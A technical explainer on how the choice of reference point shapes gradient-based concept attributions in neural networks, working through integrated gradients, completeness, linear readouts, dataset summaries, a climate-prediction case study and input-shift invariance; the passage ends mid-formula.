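# How gradient-based concept attributions in neural networks depend on the reference point

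## What is a concept attribution, and where does a reference point enter it?

A concept attribution is a number that measures how much a human-understandable concept, such as stripes in a photograph or rudeness in a text, contributed to one output of a neural network. Older methods in explainable AI, the field concerned with making the behavior of trained networks understandable to people, score the raw input instead. For an image classifier, they produce a heat map over the pixels, which for a picture labeled "golf ball" is usually brightest on the ball. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a map doesn't show whether the round shape, the dimples or some other feature led to the label. Finding out requires locating the concept inside the network and scoring it there. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, describes the same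 procedure for text, in which each concept is mapped to a vector or subspace in the network's internal numbers and the attribution measures how movement along it affects the output.

To say how much the stripes added to a "zebra" label, one has to compare the image with something else, such as the same animal without stripes, a black image, or the average of many photographs. This point of comparison is the reference, which many papers call the baseline. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the methods that split an output into a sum of contributions. They hold that every such method needs a reference, whether or not its users state one.

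### Activations, readouts and concept directions

A neural network computes its output in layers, so we can choose a layer and split the network there. The first part, the encoder h, turns an input x into a list of numbers, the activation z = h(x). The second part, the readout s, turns the activation into the output to be explained, such as the raw score for "zebra" before scores are converted into probabilities. The whole network is then f(x) = s(h(x)). *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) uses this split to describe a wide range of concept methods in one notation. The choice of layer matters because it determines how complex the readout is. If the split is just before the final layer of a classifier, the readout is often only a weighted sum plus a constant, but with an earlier split it can contain several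 nonlinear layers.

The gradient of the readout, ∇s(z), lists how fast the output changes with each coordinate of the activation z. The slope in any direction is the dot product ∇s(z)·v, where v is the unit vector in that direction.

That second fact is what makes gradients useful for concepts. A concept need not coincide with any single coordinate of the activation, so researchers represent it by a concept direction, a vector in activation space along which they take the concept to vary. They usually estimate it from examples. If they do so by separating the activations of concept examples from those of other examples, the result is a concept activation vector, or CAV. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced CAVs and defined conceptual sensitivity as the slope of the readout along one:

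S(z) = lim (ε→0) [s(z + εv) − s(z)] / ε = ∇s(z)·v

Take a readout small enough to check by hand. Let v₁ and v₂ be two concept directions, perpendicular to each other and of length one, and let every activation be a mixture z = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂. The concept coordinate c₁ = v₁·z measures how much of concept 1 is present, and c₂ = v₂·z does the same for concept 2. The readout is

s = 2c₁ − c₂ + 0.5

and the input to explain has the coordinates (3, 1), so the output is 6 − 1 + 0.5 = 5.5. For concreteness, think of the output as a zebra score, of c₁ as stripes and of c₂ as spots.

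A small step ε along v₁ changes the output from 5.5 to 5.5 + 2ε, so the conceptual sensitivity to stripes is 2. The same step along v₂ changes it to 5.5 − ε, so the sensitivity to spots is −1. When the readout is linear with weight vector w, conceptual sensitivity is always w·v, which is how *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) states it. Neither sensitivity depends on the 3 or the 1, so a picture with almost no stripes would also have a sensitivity to stripes of 2.

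### Sensitivity and attribution

Whether that is a defect depends on what one wants to know. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. An investor with one more dollar to invest should compare the slopes, 1.05 and 10, and choose the second investment. But suppose the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, and wants to know where the final $115,000 came from. The first investment supplied $105,000 and the second $10,000, which reverses the ranking.

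The slopes are sensitivities, which describe what a small change would do, and the dollar amounts are attributions, which describe what each investment contributed. Ancona and colleagues call these "local" and "global" attribution. Their labels can be confusing because writers on concepts tend to use "local" for explaining a single input and "global" for explaining a whole class. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), which is about explanations of language models, uses the word "sensitivity" for gradients and adds that a model can be sensitive to an input that didn't matter for the prediction.

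You can tell whether a score is a sensitivity or an attribution from its units. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks in geoscience, explains that a sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, while an attribution is measured in units of output. If a network predicts a river level in meters from rainfall in millimeters, its sensitivity to rain is in meters per millimeter, and the rain's contribution to today's level is in meters. Because of this difference in units, we cannot expect slopes to add up to an output. In the zebra example they add up to 1, which is unrelated to 5.5.

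Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, raise the objection against conceptual sensitivity in particular. A high value means that the gradient aligns well with the concept direction, but it does not measure how much the concept contributed to the decision. When the value is high, moving along the concept direction might raise a predicted probability from 0.1 to 0.9, or only from 0.9 to 0.92.

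The simplest repair is to multiply each slope by the amount of the concept that is present. This gives gradient times activation:

Gᵢ(c) = cᵢ × ∂s/∂cᵢ

Here the derivative is the one at the input's own coordinates c. *ConSim* (2025), which tests whether concept explanations help a language model predict another model's outputs, uses this product as its importance score because it is simple and takes little compute. The product has the unit of an attribution. But cᵢ is an amount, and any amount is measured from some starting point. Here that point is zero, so the score has a reference point even though the formula has no symbol for one. Ancona and colleagues note that the dollar figures in their investment example assume a zero baseline.

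The formula does not need perpendicular directions. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) writes an activation approximately as a weighted sum of k concept directions, z ≈ u₁v₁ + … + uₖvₖ. It feeds that sum into the readout and treats the weights u like pixels, so a family of pixel attribution methods can be applied to concepts. The plain derivative with respect to uᵢ is again conceptual sensitivity. When the directions are not perpendicular, however, uᵢ no longer equals vᵢ·z, and how much of a concept counts as present depends on which other concepts are in the list.

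### Integrated gradients and completeness

Both scores so far use the slope at a single point, which can be misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2, the slope and the slope times the input are therefore both zero, even though the output is 1 higher than at x = 0.

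Their remedy, integrated gradients (IG), replaces the slope at the input with the average slope on the way there. Choose a reference input x′, draw the straight line from x′ to x, average the gradient along it, and multiply by the distance covered. For pixel i of an image x and a network F:

IGᵢ(x, x′) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the one-input network, with x = 2 and x′ = 0, the distance is 2 and the average slope is 1/2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the full rise in the output. For real networks, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually approximate the integral to within 5%. If the sum uses only one point, the input itself, and the reference is zero, the attribution becomes the input times its gradient, as Sarpong and Commey observe.

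The version for concepts has the same form, with concept coordinates in place of pixels and the readout in place of the whole network:

IGᵢ(c, c′) = (cᵢ − c′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂s/∂cᵢ (c′ + α(c − c′)) dα

IG has a property that plain slopes lack. Its attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the reference:

IG₁ + IG₂ + … + IGₖ = s(c) − s(c′)

The IG scores sum to s(c) − s(c′), a property called completeness. To prove it, let p(α) = s(c′ + α(c − c′)) be the output at the fraction α of the way from reference to input. By the chain rule, the slope of p at α is the sum over all coordinates of (cᵢ − c′ᵢ) × ∂s/∂cᵢ at that point of the line. Integrating the slope from 0 to 1 gives p(1) − p(0), which is s(c) − s(c′), and integrating the sum gives the total of the IG scores. The proof also works for ReLU networks, despite their kinks, because the output is continuous and the gradient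 exists almost everywhere.

Attributions computed only from gradients and concept coordinates cannot always add up to the output itself. Adding 10 to the readout at every activation raises the output by 10 but leaves the gradients and coordinates unchanged. The attributions therefore stay the same, so they cannot add up to both the old output and the new one. They can add up to a difference between two outputs, because the extra 10 cancels, but a difference requires a second point. The constant 0.5 in the zebra example raises the same problem, since it comes from neither stripes nor spots.

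Kůr and colleagues write the constant as a separate term. Their definition requires the attributions plus a baseline value b to equal the output, where b is the output when all concept coordinates are zero. The definition therefore still uses a second point, which is the origin.

Completeness holds for a full set of coordinates, but a list of concepts is rarely one. Fel and colleagues rebuild the activation from its concepts only approximately, so IG on the concept coordinates accounts for the output from the rebuilt activation, which can differ from the real output. Schrouff and colleagues score one concept direction at a time by multiplying the change along v, from reference to input, by the average slope along v. This ignores movement in all other directions, and they state that their score does not satisfy completeness. De Santis and colleagues start from IG on every unit of a layer,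 which is complete at whichever layer they choose, and then weight these attributions by how closely each channel follows the concept. They warn against summing the results because concepts such as "car" and "wheel" overlap.

### Three choices that can act as a reference

"Reference" usually means the starting point of an IG path, c′ in the formula. Changing it changes both the stretch of activation space over which IG averages the slope and the distance by which it multiplies that average. De Santis and colleagues start from an all-zero activation, as do Fel and colleagues. Schrouff and colleagues tried several starting points, including the input's own activation with the concept removed.

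Conceptual sensitivity has no c′, but its gradient must still be taken at some point. Its definition compares s(z + εv) with s(z), so the activation z is itself the reference for the slightly altered activation. The choice of point makes no difference for the zebra readout, whose slopes are 2 and −1 everywhere, but it matters for the one-input ReLU network, whose slope is 1 at x = 0.5 and 0 at x = 2. Analysts tend not to notice they have made this choice, because the input being explained is such an obvious place to take the gradient.

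The contrast set, the examples without the concept, enters earlier, when one finds the direction v. De Santis and colleagues compute their CAV by averaging the activations of concept images and subtracting the average for random images. The random images play the same role in this subtraction as the reference does in IG. Kim and colleagues usually used random images too, but they also built relative CAVs, for example by contrasting striped textures with dotted and meshed ones. The slope along this relative CAV concerns stripes as opposed to other patterns, rather than stripes as opposed to almost anything, so it need not agree with the slope along a CAV built with random images. The zebra example avoids the choice of contrast set only because v₁ and v₂ are given in advance.

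One score can involve more than one of these choices. Schrouff and colleagues illustrate their method with pictures of colored bars, where the concept is red, the contrast set consists of green bars, and the IG path can start from a black image. The resulting score reflects movement toward red and away from green along that path. Reporting only the black baseline would leave out the green contrast set.

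### What the 2017 paper asked of a reference

Economists knew the IG formula before Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to neural networks. They called it the Aumann–Shapley method, published in 1974, and used it to divide the cost of a joint project among the participants according to their demands. The reference there is fixed at zero demand, which is hard to dispute because zero demand has a clear meaning. In neural networks, the user has to choose the reference.

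Sundararajan and colleagues defended the need for a reference input by appealing to how people assign blame. When people hold a cause responsible for an outcome, they consider, at least implicitly, what would have happened without it, and the reference input represents that absence. They also advised choosing a reference at which the network's output is near zero. The attributions then add up to roughly the output for the actual input, so one can read them as dividing the prediction among the input's features without mentioning the reference.

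The reference needs more than a near-zero score, because many unsuitable inputs have one. For example, a tiny, carefully designed perturbation to an image of a microscope can bring the network's score for "elephant" to zero. If that image is the reference, an explanation of why another picture shows an elephant could contain traces of the microscope. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore also asked that the reference convey "a complete absence of signal", so that the attributions reflect only the input. For object recognition they recommended a black image. They wrote that an image of pure noise would also qualify, though black may give cleaner pictures of edges. For text they set the word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the network, to zero. In a translation model they zeroed the embeddings of every token except the start and end markers, and in a chemistry model they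 zeroed the features of atoms and pairs of atoms.

The score requirement is easier to check than the absence of signal, because anyone can run the network on a candidate reference and read off the score. Whether a reference lacks signal is a judgment, which for the black image rests on what a human viewer would regard as an empty picture. The case for a zero embedding in text is weaker, because it corresponds to no word. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged this but argued that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so that zero is the limit of unimportance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) rejects both zero and padding embeddings on the ground that the model never learned to interpret either as an absence of information. The same problem arises in the hidden layers used for concept attributions, where people don't even have an intuition about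 what looks empty. Nothing guarantees that any real input would produce an all-zero activation, or that the readout's score there is close to zero.

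## Which scores depend on the reference when the model is linear?

Hidden layers have no obvious empty state, so it helps to start with a readout simple enough that we can write down the effect of every possible reference. A linear readout is that simple:

s(z) = w·z + b

Here w holds one weight for each coordinate of the activation z, and b is a constant. Mathematicians reserve "linear" for b = 0 and call the general case affine. Splitting a classifier just before its final layer often gives such a readout, and *ConSim* splits language models there. What follows applies to raw class scores. Kůr and colleagues point out that a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities, generally makes the readout nonlinear.

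### Slopes and attributions in a linear readout

If we put the linear readout into the definition of conceptual sensitivity, almost everything cancels:

S(z) = lim (ε→0) [w·(z + εv) + b − w·z − b] / ε = w·v

Both z and b have dropped out, so for a given v the slope is the same at every activation. The contrast set still matters because it determines v.

For IG, suppose for now that the concept directions are perpendicular, have length one and together make up the whole activation, z = c₁v₁ + … + cₖvₖ. The readout becomes

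s = (w·v₁)c₁ + … + (w·vₖ)cₖ + b

Its slope in cᵢ is w·vᵢ at every point on the line from reference to input, so the average slope is w·vᵢ too. Multiplying by the distance covered gives

IGᵢ(c, c′) = (w·vᵢ)(cᵢ − c′ᵢ) = (w·vᵢ)cᵢ − (w·vᵢ)c′ᵢ

The term (w·vᵢ)cᵢ is gradient times activation. The term (w·vᵢ)c′ᵢ depends on the reference but not on the input, so changing the reference shifts each concept's attribution by an amount that is the same for every input.

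Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2023), in *Carefully Choose the Baseline*, make the same point about a model that adds up weighted inputs, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …. Input i contributes wᵢ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ), where x̂ is the reference. This equals wᵢxᵢ, the answer that seems obvious, only if the reference is zero. They conclude that attribution without a stated reference is ill-defined, even for a model this simple. In a more recent review of explanation methods in earth science, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) agree that only plain gradients need no reference.

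The formula also shows that choosing the reference can give concept i any attribution a, as long as the concept's slope w·vᵢ isn't zero. The required reference value is c′ᵢ = cᵢ − a/(w·vᵢ). A concept with zero slope gets zero attribution from every reference.

### Two references for the zebra score

In the zebra example, the readout is s = 2c₁ − c₂ + 0.5, where c₁ is the amount of stripes and c₂ is the amount of spots. Picture A has coordinates (3, 1). With the reference (0, 0), its attributions are 2 × 3 = +6 for stripes and −1 × 1 = −1 for spots. With the reference (2.5, 4), which has slightly fewer stripes and many more spots than picture A, the attributions become 2 × (3 − 2.5) = +1 for stripes and −1 × (1 − 4) = +3 for spots.

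Both pairs satisfy completeness. The output at (0, 0) is 0.5, and 6 − 1 = 5.5 − 0.5. The output at (2.5, 4) is 1.5, and 1 + 3 = 5.5 − 1.5. Changing the reference moves the attribution to spots from −1 to +3, which is now larger than the attribution to stripes, although the slopes are still 2 and −1. Spots lower the score everywhere, and their attribution is positive only because picture A has fewer of them than the reference. The +3 therefore doesn't mean that the network treats spots as evidence for a zebra.

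References that meet Sundararajan and colleagues' advice to choose a near-zero output can still give different attributions. The references (0, 0.5) and (2.5, 5.5) both give an output of exactly zero. Picture A's attributions are +6 and −0.5 from the first reference, and +1 and +4.5 from the second. Both pairs add up to 5.5, so the requirement fixes the total but not how it is divided.

Now add picture B, with coordinates (1, 2) and an output of 0.5:

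| | Output | Stripes, from (0, 0) | Spots, from (0, 0) | Stripes, from (2.5, 4) | Spots, from (2.5, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A | 5.5 | +6 | −1 | +1 | +3 |
| Picture B | 0.5 | +2 | −2 | −3 | +2 |
| A minus B | 5 | +4 | +1 | +4 | +1 |

The bottom row is the same under both references because subtracting B's attributions from A's cancels the constant that the reference added. The difference is (w·vᵢ)(cᵢᴬ − cᵢᴮ), which is also the IG attribution for A with B as the reference. Stripes therefore account for 4 of the 5 points by which A outscores B, whichever reference we use to compute the two pictures' attributions. Picture B still serves as a reference in this comparison, but that choice is part of asking why A outscores B.

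For the same reason, the reference cannot change how pictures rank by their attribution to stripes, or how that attribution correlates with other measurements. It can change the sign of an attribution, the ranking of concepts within a picture, and claims such as "stripes made up 80% of the score". The cancellation also occurs in additive models, but it can fail when concepts interact.

### Averages over a dataset

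Often the aim is to find out which concepts matter to the model in general, and a natural way to do so is to average each concept's attributions over many inputs. If c̄ᵢ is the dataset average of cᵢ, the average attribution in a linear model is

(w·vᵢ)(c̄ᵢ − c′ᵢ)

A concept's average score over the dataset is zero when the reference is the dataset mean, however steep the concept's slope. Otherwise, the average depends on how far the reference lies from the mean. For a given model and dataset, the choice of reference therefore determines how the concepts rank.

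Averaging absolute or squared values prevents positive and negative attributions from canceling, but it doesn't remove the reference. The average absolute attribution is |w·vᵢ| times the average distance between cᵢ and c′ᵢ, which is smallest when the reference is the median. For squares, the average is

(w·vᵢ)² × [variance of cᵢ + (c̄ᵢ − c′ᵢ)²]

If the reference is far from the data, the squared distance outweighs the variance, and the ranking depends mostly on where the reference is. In the next table, pictures A and B are the whole dataset, with mean (2, 1.5). Each cell gives the value for stripes, then spots.

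| Reference | Average | Average absolute value | Average square | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | +4, −1.5 | 4, 1.5 | 20, 2.5 | 2, 0.5 |
| (2.5, 4) | −1, +2.5 | 2, 2.5 | 5, 6.5 | 2, 0.5 |
| Mean (2, 1.5) | 0, 0 | 2, 0.5 | 4, 0.25 | 2, 0.5 |

Stripes lead by absolute and squared values when the reference is (0, 0), and spots lead when it is (2.5, 4). Only the standard deviation of the attributions stays the same, because changing the reference adds a constant to all of a concept's attributions, which does not change their spread. The standard deviation could therefore serve as a global score that needs no reference, but it measures how much a concept makes outputs differ across the dataset. It equals |w·vᵢ| times the standard deviation of cᵢ, so if every picture had the same amount of stripes, stripes would score zero even with the steepest slope of all. Fel and colleagues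 have a similar worry that principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most, can miss the dog's head if every picture of a dog has one.

Taking the maximum instead of the average doesn't remove the dependence on the reference either. *ConSim* defines the global importance of a concept for a class as its largest gradient-times-activation score among the training examples that the model assigns to that class. In our two-picture dataset, the maxima are 6 for stripes and −1 for spots with the reference at (0, 0), but 1 and 3 with the reference at (2.5, 4). The choice of reference could therefore affect which concepts people see in an explanation, because *ConSim* drops concepts whose normalized importance stays below a threshold.

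Another way to summarize a dataset is to count how often each concept ranks first. Fel and colleagues do this with IG scores from a zero reference, computed just before the final layer of an image classifier. For the class "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the images. Such a count can change completely with the reference. Stripes rank first in both of our pictures from (0, 0), but spots rank first in both from (2.5, 4). Fel and colleagues also draw maps that place images with similar attributions close together and color each image by its top concept. With a linear readout, a new reference shifts every image's attributions by the same amount, so the distances between images and the clusters they form would stay the same, though the colors could change.

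*Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) groups inputs with similar attributions. On a synthetic dataset, the number of inputs in each group varied greatly with the IG reference. This would not happen with a linear model if the groups were based on plain distances between attributions, so the cause must be either nonlinearity in the network or a way of comparing inputs that is sensitive to a shift in attributions, such as comparing rankings.

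Absolute values also hide the direction of a concept's effect. Higgs and colleagues tested explanation methods on a network that forecasts Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three equations. Correlations between plain gradients and scores of the gradient-times-input kind were between −0.08 and 0.02 when the signs were kept, but rose to as much as 0.35 with absolute values. Someone who looks only at magnitudes could thus mistake a sensitivity and an attribution for two rough measurements of the same thing.

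### When concept directions overlap

So far the concept directions have been perpendicular, but directions found from examples rarely are. Suppose many of the example pictures for spots also contained some stripes, so that the spots direction tilts toward stripes and becomes 0.6v₁ + 0.8v₂, which still has length one. The network and picture A's activation, 3v₁ + v₂, are unchanged.

The conceptual sensitivity to "spots" is the slope along the tilted direction, 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, so it is now positive. This value is correct for the tilted direction, even if that isn't the direction we wanted.

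The amount of each concept now depends on whether we measure it by dot products or by weights. The dot products of the activation with the two directions are 3 for stripes and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 for spots. For the directions to add up to the activation, their weights must be 2.25 for stripes and 1.25 for spots.

From a zero reference, the attributions should add up to 5. Multiplying slopes by dot products gives 6 and 1.04, which add up to 7.04. The sum is too large because the two directions overlap and the dot products count the shared part twice. Multiplying slopes by weights gives 4.5 and 0.5, which do add up to 5. But the attribution to stripes is now 4.5 instead of 6, even though only the other concept on the list has changed.

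Overlap also complicates the effect of changing the reference. Suppose we add one unit of stripes to the reference by moving it along v₁. With weights, only the attribution to stripes changes. With dot products, the reference also gains 0.6 units of "spots", so the attribution to spots changes too. In both versions, the reference still cancels when we subtract one picture's attributions from another's, because it adds only a constant for each concept.

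If there are more concept directions than dimensions, many sets of weights reconstruct the same activation, so the attributions depend on the procedure that picks one. Fel and colleagues favor non-negative matrix factorization, which allows only non-negative weights and finds them by a nonlinear procedure. With this method, "the dataset mean" can refer to either the average of the weights over the dataset or the weights found for the average activation, and the two generally differ. Average attributions are zero only if the reference is the average of the weights.

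### What has been proved for concept methods

Fel and colleagues derived what several attribution methods reduce to when the readout is linear. Let gᵢ be the slope w·vᵢ and uᵢ the weight of concept i. The plain gradient gives gᵢ, and so does SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Gradient times activation, IG from a zero reference, and occlusion all give gᵢuᵢ. Occlusion measures how much the output drops when a concept's weight is set to zero. Their appendix has half of gᵢuᵢ for IG because it differentiates with respect to the input instead of the point on the path. The factor of one half doesn't change rankings but would break completeness. Ancona and colleagues had already proved that gradient times activation, IG and occlusion agree for ordinary input features in a linear model, provided the reference is zero.

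Fel and colleagues then prove that with a linear readout, gradient times activation, IG, occlusion and RISE all achieve the best possible result on three tests. RISE averages the output over many random maskings of the other concepts. The deletion test removes concepts from most to least important and measures how fast the output falls. The insertion test starts with no concepts and adds the most important ones first, so a good ranking makes the output rise quickly. The fidelity test removes random sets of concepts and correlates the drop in output with the sum of the removed concepts' scores.

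The proof uses the fact that, in a linear readout, removing concept i lowers the output by gᵢuᵢ regardless of which other concepts have already been removed. Removing concepts in decreasing order of gᵢuᵢ therefore lowers the output fastest. The scores of any set of concepts also add up to exactly the drop caused by removing that set, so the correlation is 1. RISE qualifies because its score is a constant plus half of gᵢuᵢ, which leaves the order unchanged.

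"Removing" a concept in these tests means setting its weight to zero, so the tests have the same reference as the scores. Suppose removing a concept meant resetting it to its value in (2.5, 4) instead. Resetting the spots in picture A would lower its output from 5.5 to 2.5, while resetting the stripes would lower it only to 4.5. The deletion test would then favor the ranking that puts spots first, and the zero-reference scores would fail it. The theorem is a good reason to use gradient times activation if the reference is already zero, but it doesn't justify choosing zero. *ConSim* cites the theorem in choosing gradient times activation.

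Kůr and colleagues prove a related result about completeness. Their result involves a decoder, the function that rebuilds an activation from its concept coordinates. If the decoder followed by the readout is affine, then insertion (adding a concept to an otherwise empty list), occlusion and gradient times activation (which they call gradient times input) all give the same scores. For the stripes in picture A, insertion gives s(3, 0) − s(0, 0) = 6.5 − 0.5 = 6, occlusion gives s(3, 1) − s(0, 1) = 5.5 − (−0.5) = 6, and gradient times activation gives 2 × 3 = 6. The concept scores plus b, the output at zero concept coordinates, add up exactly to the output from the rebuilt activation.

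In an affine model, the attributions from any reference, not just zero, add up exactly to the model's output minus b, as long as b is the output at that reference. Setting every concept coordinate to zero also doesn't necessarily give a zero activation. For example, a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds activations from a few active features, usually has a decoder that adds a constant vector. When all features are zero, the decoder outputs that vector, which then serves as the reference.

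The framework also bounds what can go wrong. The attribution error is the typical gap between the model's real output and the sum of b and the attributions, where "typical" means the root of the average squared gap. It has two sources:

attribution error ≤ fidelity error + additivity error

The fidelity error comes from rebuilding the activation imperfectly. For a linear score it is at most the length of w times the typical distance between the real and the rebuilt activation. The additivity error comes from nonlinearity, and it is zero in the affine case. Beyond that case, Kůr and colleagues assume that the gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance in concept space, and prove that

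additivity error ≤ M × √(average of ‖c‖⁴)

where ‖c‖ is the length of the vector of concept coordinates. The reasoning is that a straight-line approximation to such a function over a distance d is off by at most Md²/2. One error of this size arises when one approximates the whole step between zero and c. For insertion and occlusion, approximating each concept's step separately adds errors that together come to at most M‖c‖²/2 again. The total is M‖c‖² for each input. The length ‖c‖ appears because the reference is zero. With another reference c′, the same argument gives a bound in terms of ‖c − c′‖, so the guarantee is tighter for references close to the data.

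A test of how tight the bounds are used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, split at two late points after which the readout is still affine. It used between 5 and 50 concepts, found by five methods. For the four methods with affine decoders, the additivity error was below 0.00002, which is rounding error. The fidelity bound was about four times the actual error when the network was split just before the final layer, and about ten times at the earlier split.

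The fifth method had a nonlinear decoder, for which the guarantee was too loose to be of much use. Just before the final layer, the additivity errors of insertion and occlusion ranged from about 0.8 to 4.5, and those of gradient times input from about 0.1 to 0.25. The bound on the total error was between roughly 1,700 and 2,600, and it varied by up to 40% between runs because M had to be estimated by sampling. Strictly speaking, a decoder with ReLUs has no finite M, since its gradient jumps at the kinks. The result for affine decoders is exact and has been checked in practice, while the bound for nonlinear decoders mainly establishes that the error shrinks as the curvature does.

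### Four references for one climate prediction

Mamalakis and colleagues show how the choice of reference affects a real explanation. They used 80 simulations of the earth's climate from 1850 to 2100, all run with the same climate model, historical conditions and emissions scenario. The simulations differ only in their natural fluctuations, such as the timing of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. Averaging the simulations largely removes these fluctuations and leaves the forced temperature, the part due to outside influences such as greenhouse gases, volcanoes and the sun.

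They trained a small network to predict the forced global temperature of a year from a single simulation's temperature map for that year, which has 10,512 pixels. The network has two hidden layers, with eight and five ReLU neurons. It learned from 70 simulations, and on the other ten its average error was about 0.07°C. For the 2022 map of one simulation it predicted 15.4°C, almost exactly the true value. They then explained this one prediction from four references:

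| Reference map | Output at the reference | Total to attribute | Where the attributions were largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0°C | +15.4°C | Between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| Year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

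The totals have to differ because of completeness, but the regions that stand out also change. The Himalayas matter a great deal when the reference is 1850–1880 but don't stand out when it is zero. Many places in the deep tropics stand out only when the reference is zero.

The linear formula explains most of this. Mamalakis and colleagues describe the task as close to linear, so each pixel's attribution should be roughly its slope times its distance from the reference. A tropical pixel at 27°C differs from a map of zeros by 27 degrees, but from its own 1850–1880 average by only about a degree. With a small slope, its attribution is therefore large when the reference is zero and very small when the reference is that average.

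This makes some of their readings more convincing than others. Any nearly linear network with positive slopes in the tropics would produce a map like the zero-reference one, because the tropics are warm. The map is therefore weak evidence for their inference that the network has learned that the globe cannot be at 0°C because of the heat stored in the tropics and subtropics. The network also never saw a map of zeros in training. Their findings about regions with a small slope are more reliable, because a linear model's slopes don't depend on the reference. A region has a small slope if it is far from its reference value but receives little attribution. The high latitudes warmed strongly between 1850–1880 and 2022 but received little attribution, which they explain by large natural fluctuations that make these regions poor predictors. The eastern tropical Pacific also received little, although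 an El Niño pattern made it clearly different between 2022 and 2025.

Mamalakis and colleagues computed every map twice, with IG and with Deep SHAP. Deep SHAP approximates Shapley values, a game-theory measure of what a feature adds on average across all combinations of the other features. Given the same reference, the two methods produced almost identical maps, as they must when a model is linear. If one method had used the zero map and the other the 1850–1880 average, a reader could easily have concluded that the methods disagree. The researchers therefore advise using the same reference for all methods in a comparison. That reference has to be zero if one of the methods is gradient times input.

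The paper reports very similar results for a network with 12 hidden layers and takes them as confirmation that the reference matters whatever the architecture. They do show that the effect isn't limited to tiny networks. But a deeper network trained on a nearly linear task may also end up nearly linear, so these results are weak evidence about networks whose gradients vary strongly between inputs.

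The study has a ground truth for the prediction, since the forced temperature is known from the 80 simulations, but none for the attributions. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021) uses synthetic data built so that one can derive the correct attribution of every input. Even this kind of ground truth needs a reference. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* uses artificial images in which circular frames count toward one class and square frames toward another, and it notes that the correct signs hold only with a blank image as the reference.

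## What happens to attributions when the data or the activations are shifted by a constant?

A blank image is all zeros only if black is coded as 0. Many datasets code pixels from 0 for black to 1 for white, but subtracting 1 from every pixel shifts the range to −1 to 0 without changing the pictures. A network needs only a small correction to produce the same outputs from the recoded pictures. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) asked whether the explanations from saliency methods also stay the same. These methods score each part of an input, usually to draw a heat map.

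### Two networks with the same weights and outputs

A neuron in the first layer of a network f₁ computes w·x + b before its nonlinearity. If we add a constant vector m to every input, this value rises by w·m, so we subtract w·m from the bias:

w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

Making this correction for every first-layer neuron gives a second network, f₂. Its first layer gives the same outputs for x + m as the first layer of f₁ gives for x, so the later layers also match, and f₂(x + m) = f₁(x) for every input x. The two networks have the same weights, and the gradient of f₂ at x + m equals the gradient of f₁ at x.

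Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues argue that a reliable method should then give both networks the same attributions, a requirement they call input invariance. They meant it to supplement implementation invariance, an axiom from Sundararajan and colleagues that requires equal attributions for two networks whose outputs are equal for all inputs. That axiom doesn't apply here because f₁ and f₂ generally produce different outputs for the same input values, and agree only when the data are shifted by m.

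The test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in white on black. The first network had three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons and took pixels between 0 and 1. The second took pixels between −1 and 0, so m was −1 everywhere. Both classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. The plain gradient gave identical maps for the two networks, as did Guided Backprop and PatternNet, two methods that send a modified gradient back through the network. Methods that divide up the output gave mixed results. The researchers then tried a second shift, in which m was a picture of a checkerboard:

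| Method | Reference | Map after shift of −1 | Map after checkerboard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Zero, built in | Changed | Changed |
| IG | Zero | Changed | Changed |
| IG | Black image | Same | Changed |
| Deep Taylor Decomposition | Zero at each neuron | Changed | Changed |
| PatternAttribution | Estimated from data at each neuron | Same | Same |

SmoothGrad kept or lost the invariance along with the method whose maps it averaged.

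The problem is easiest to see with gradient times input. In the first code, a black background pixel gets no attribution, whatever its slope, because its value is 0. In the second code, the white strokes of the digit have the value 0 and get no attribution, while the background pixels receive minus their slope. IG's zero reference is a black picture in the first code and a white one in the second. The black reference did better because the researchers set it to the lowest pixel value in the dataset, which moved from 0 to −1 with the data. But this reference has the same value at every pixel, so a checkerboard in the data remains in the difference between input and reference and shows up in the heat map.

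The same trick can plant a chosen picture in an explanation. Let g be the gradient for one particular digit x, and let ŝ be the attribution map we would like to see. If we shift the data by

m = ŝ/g − x

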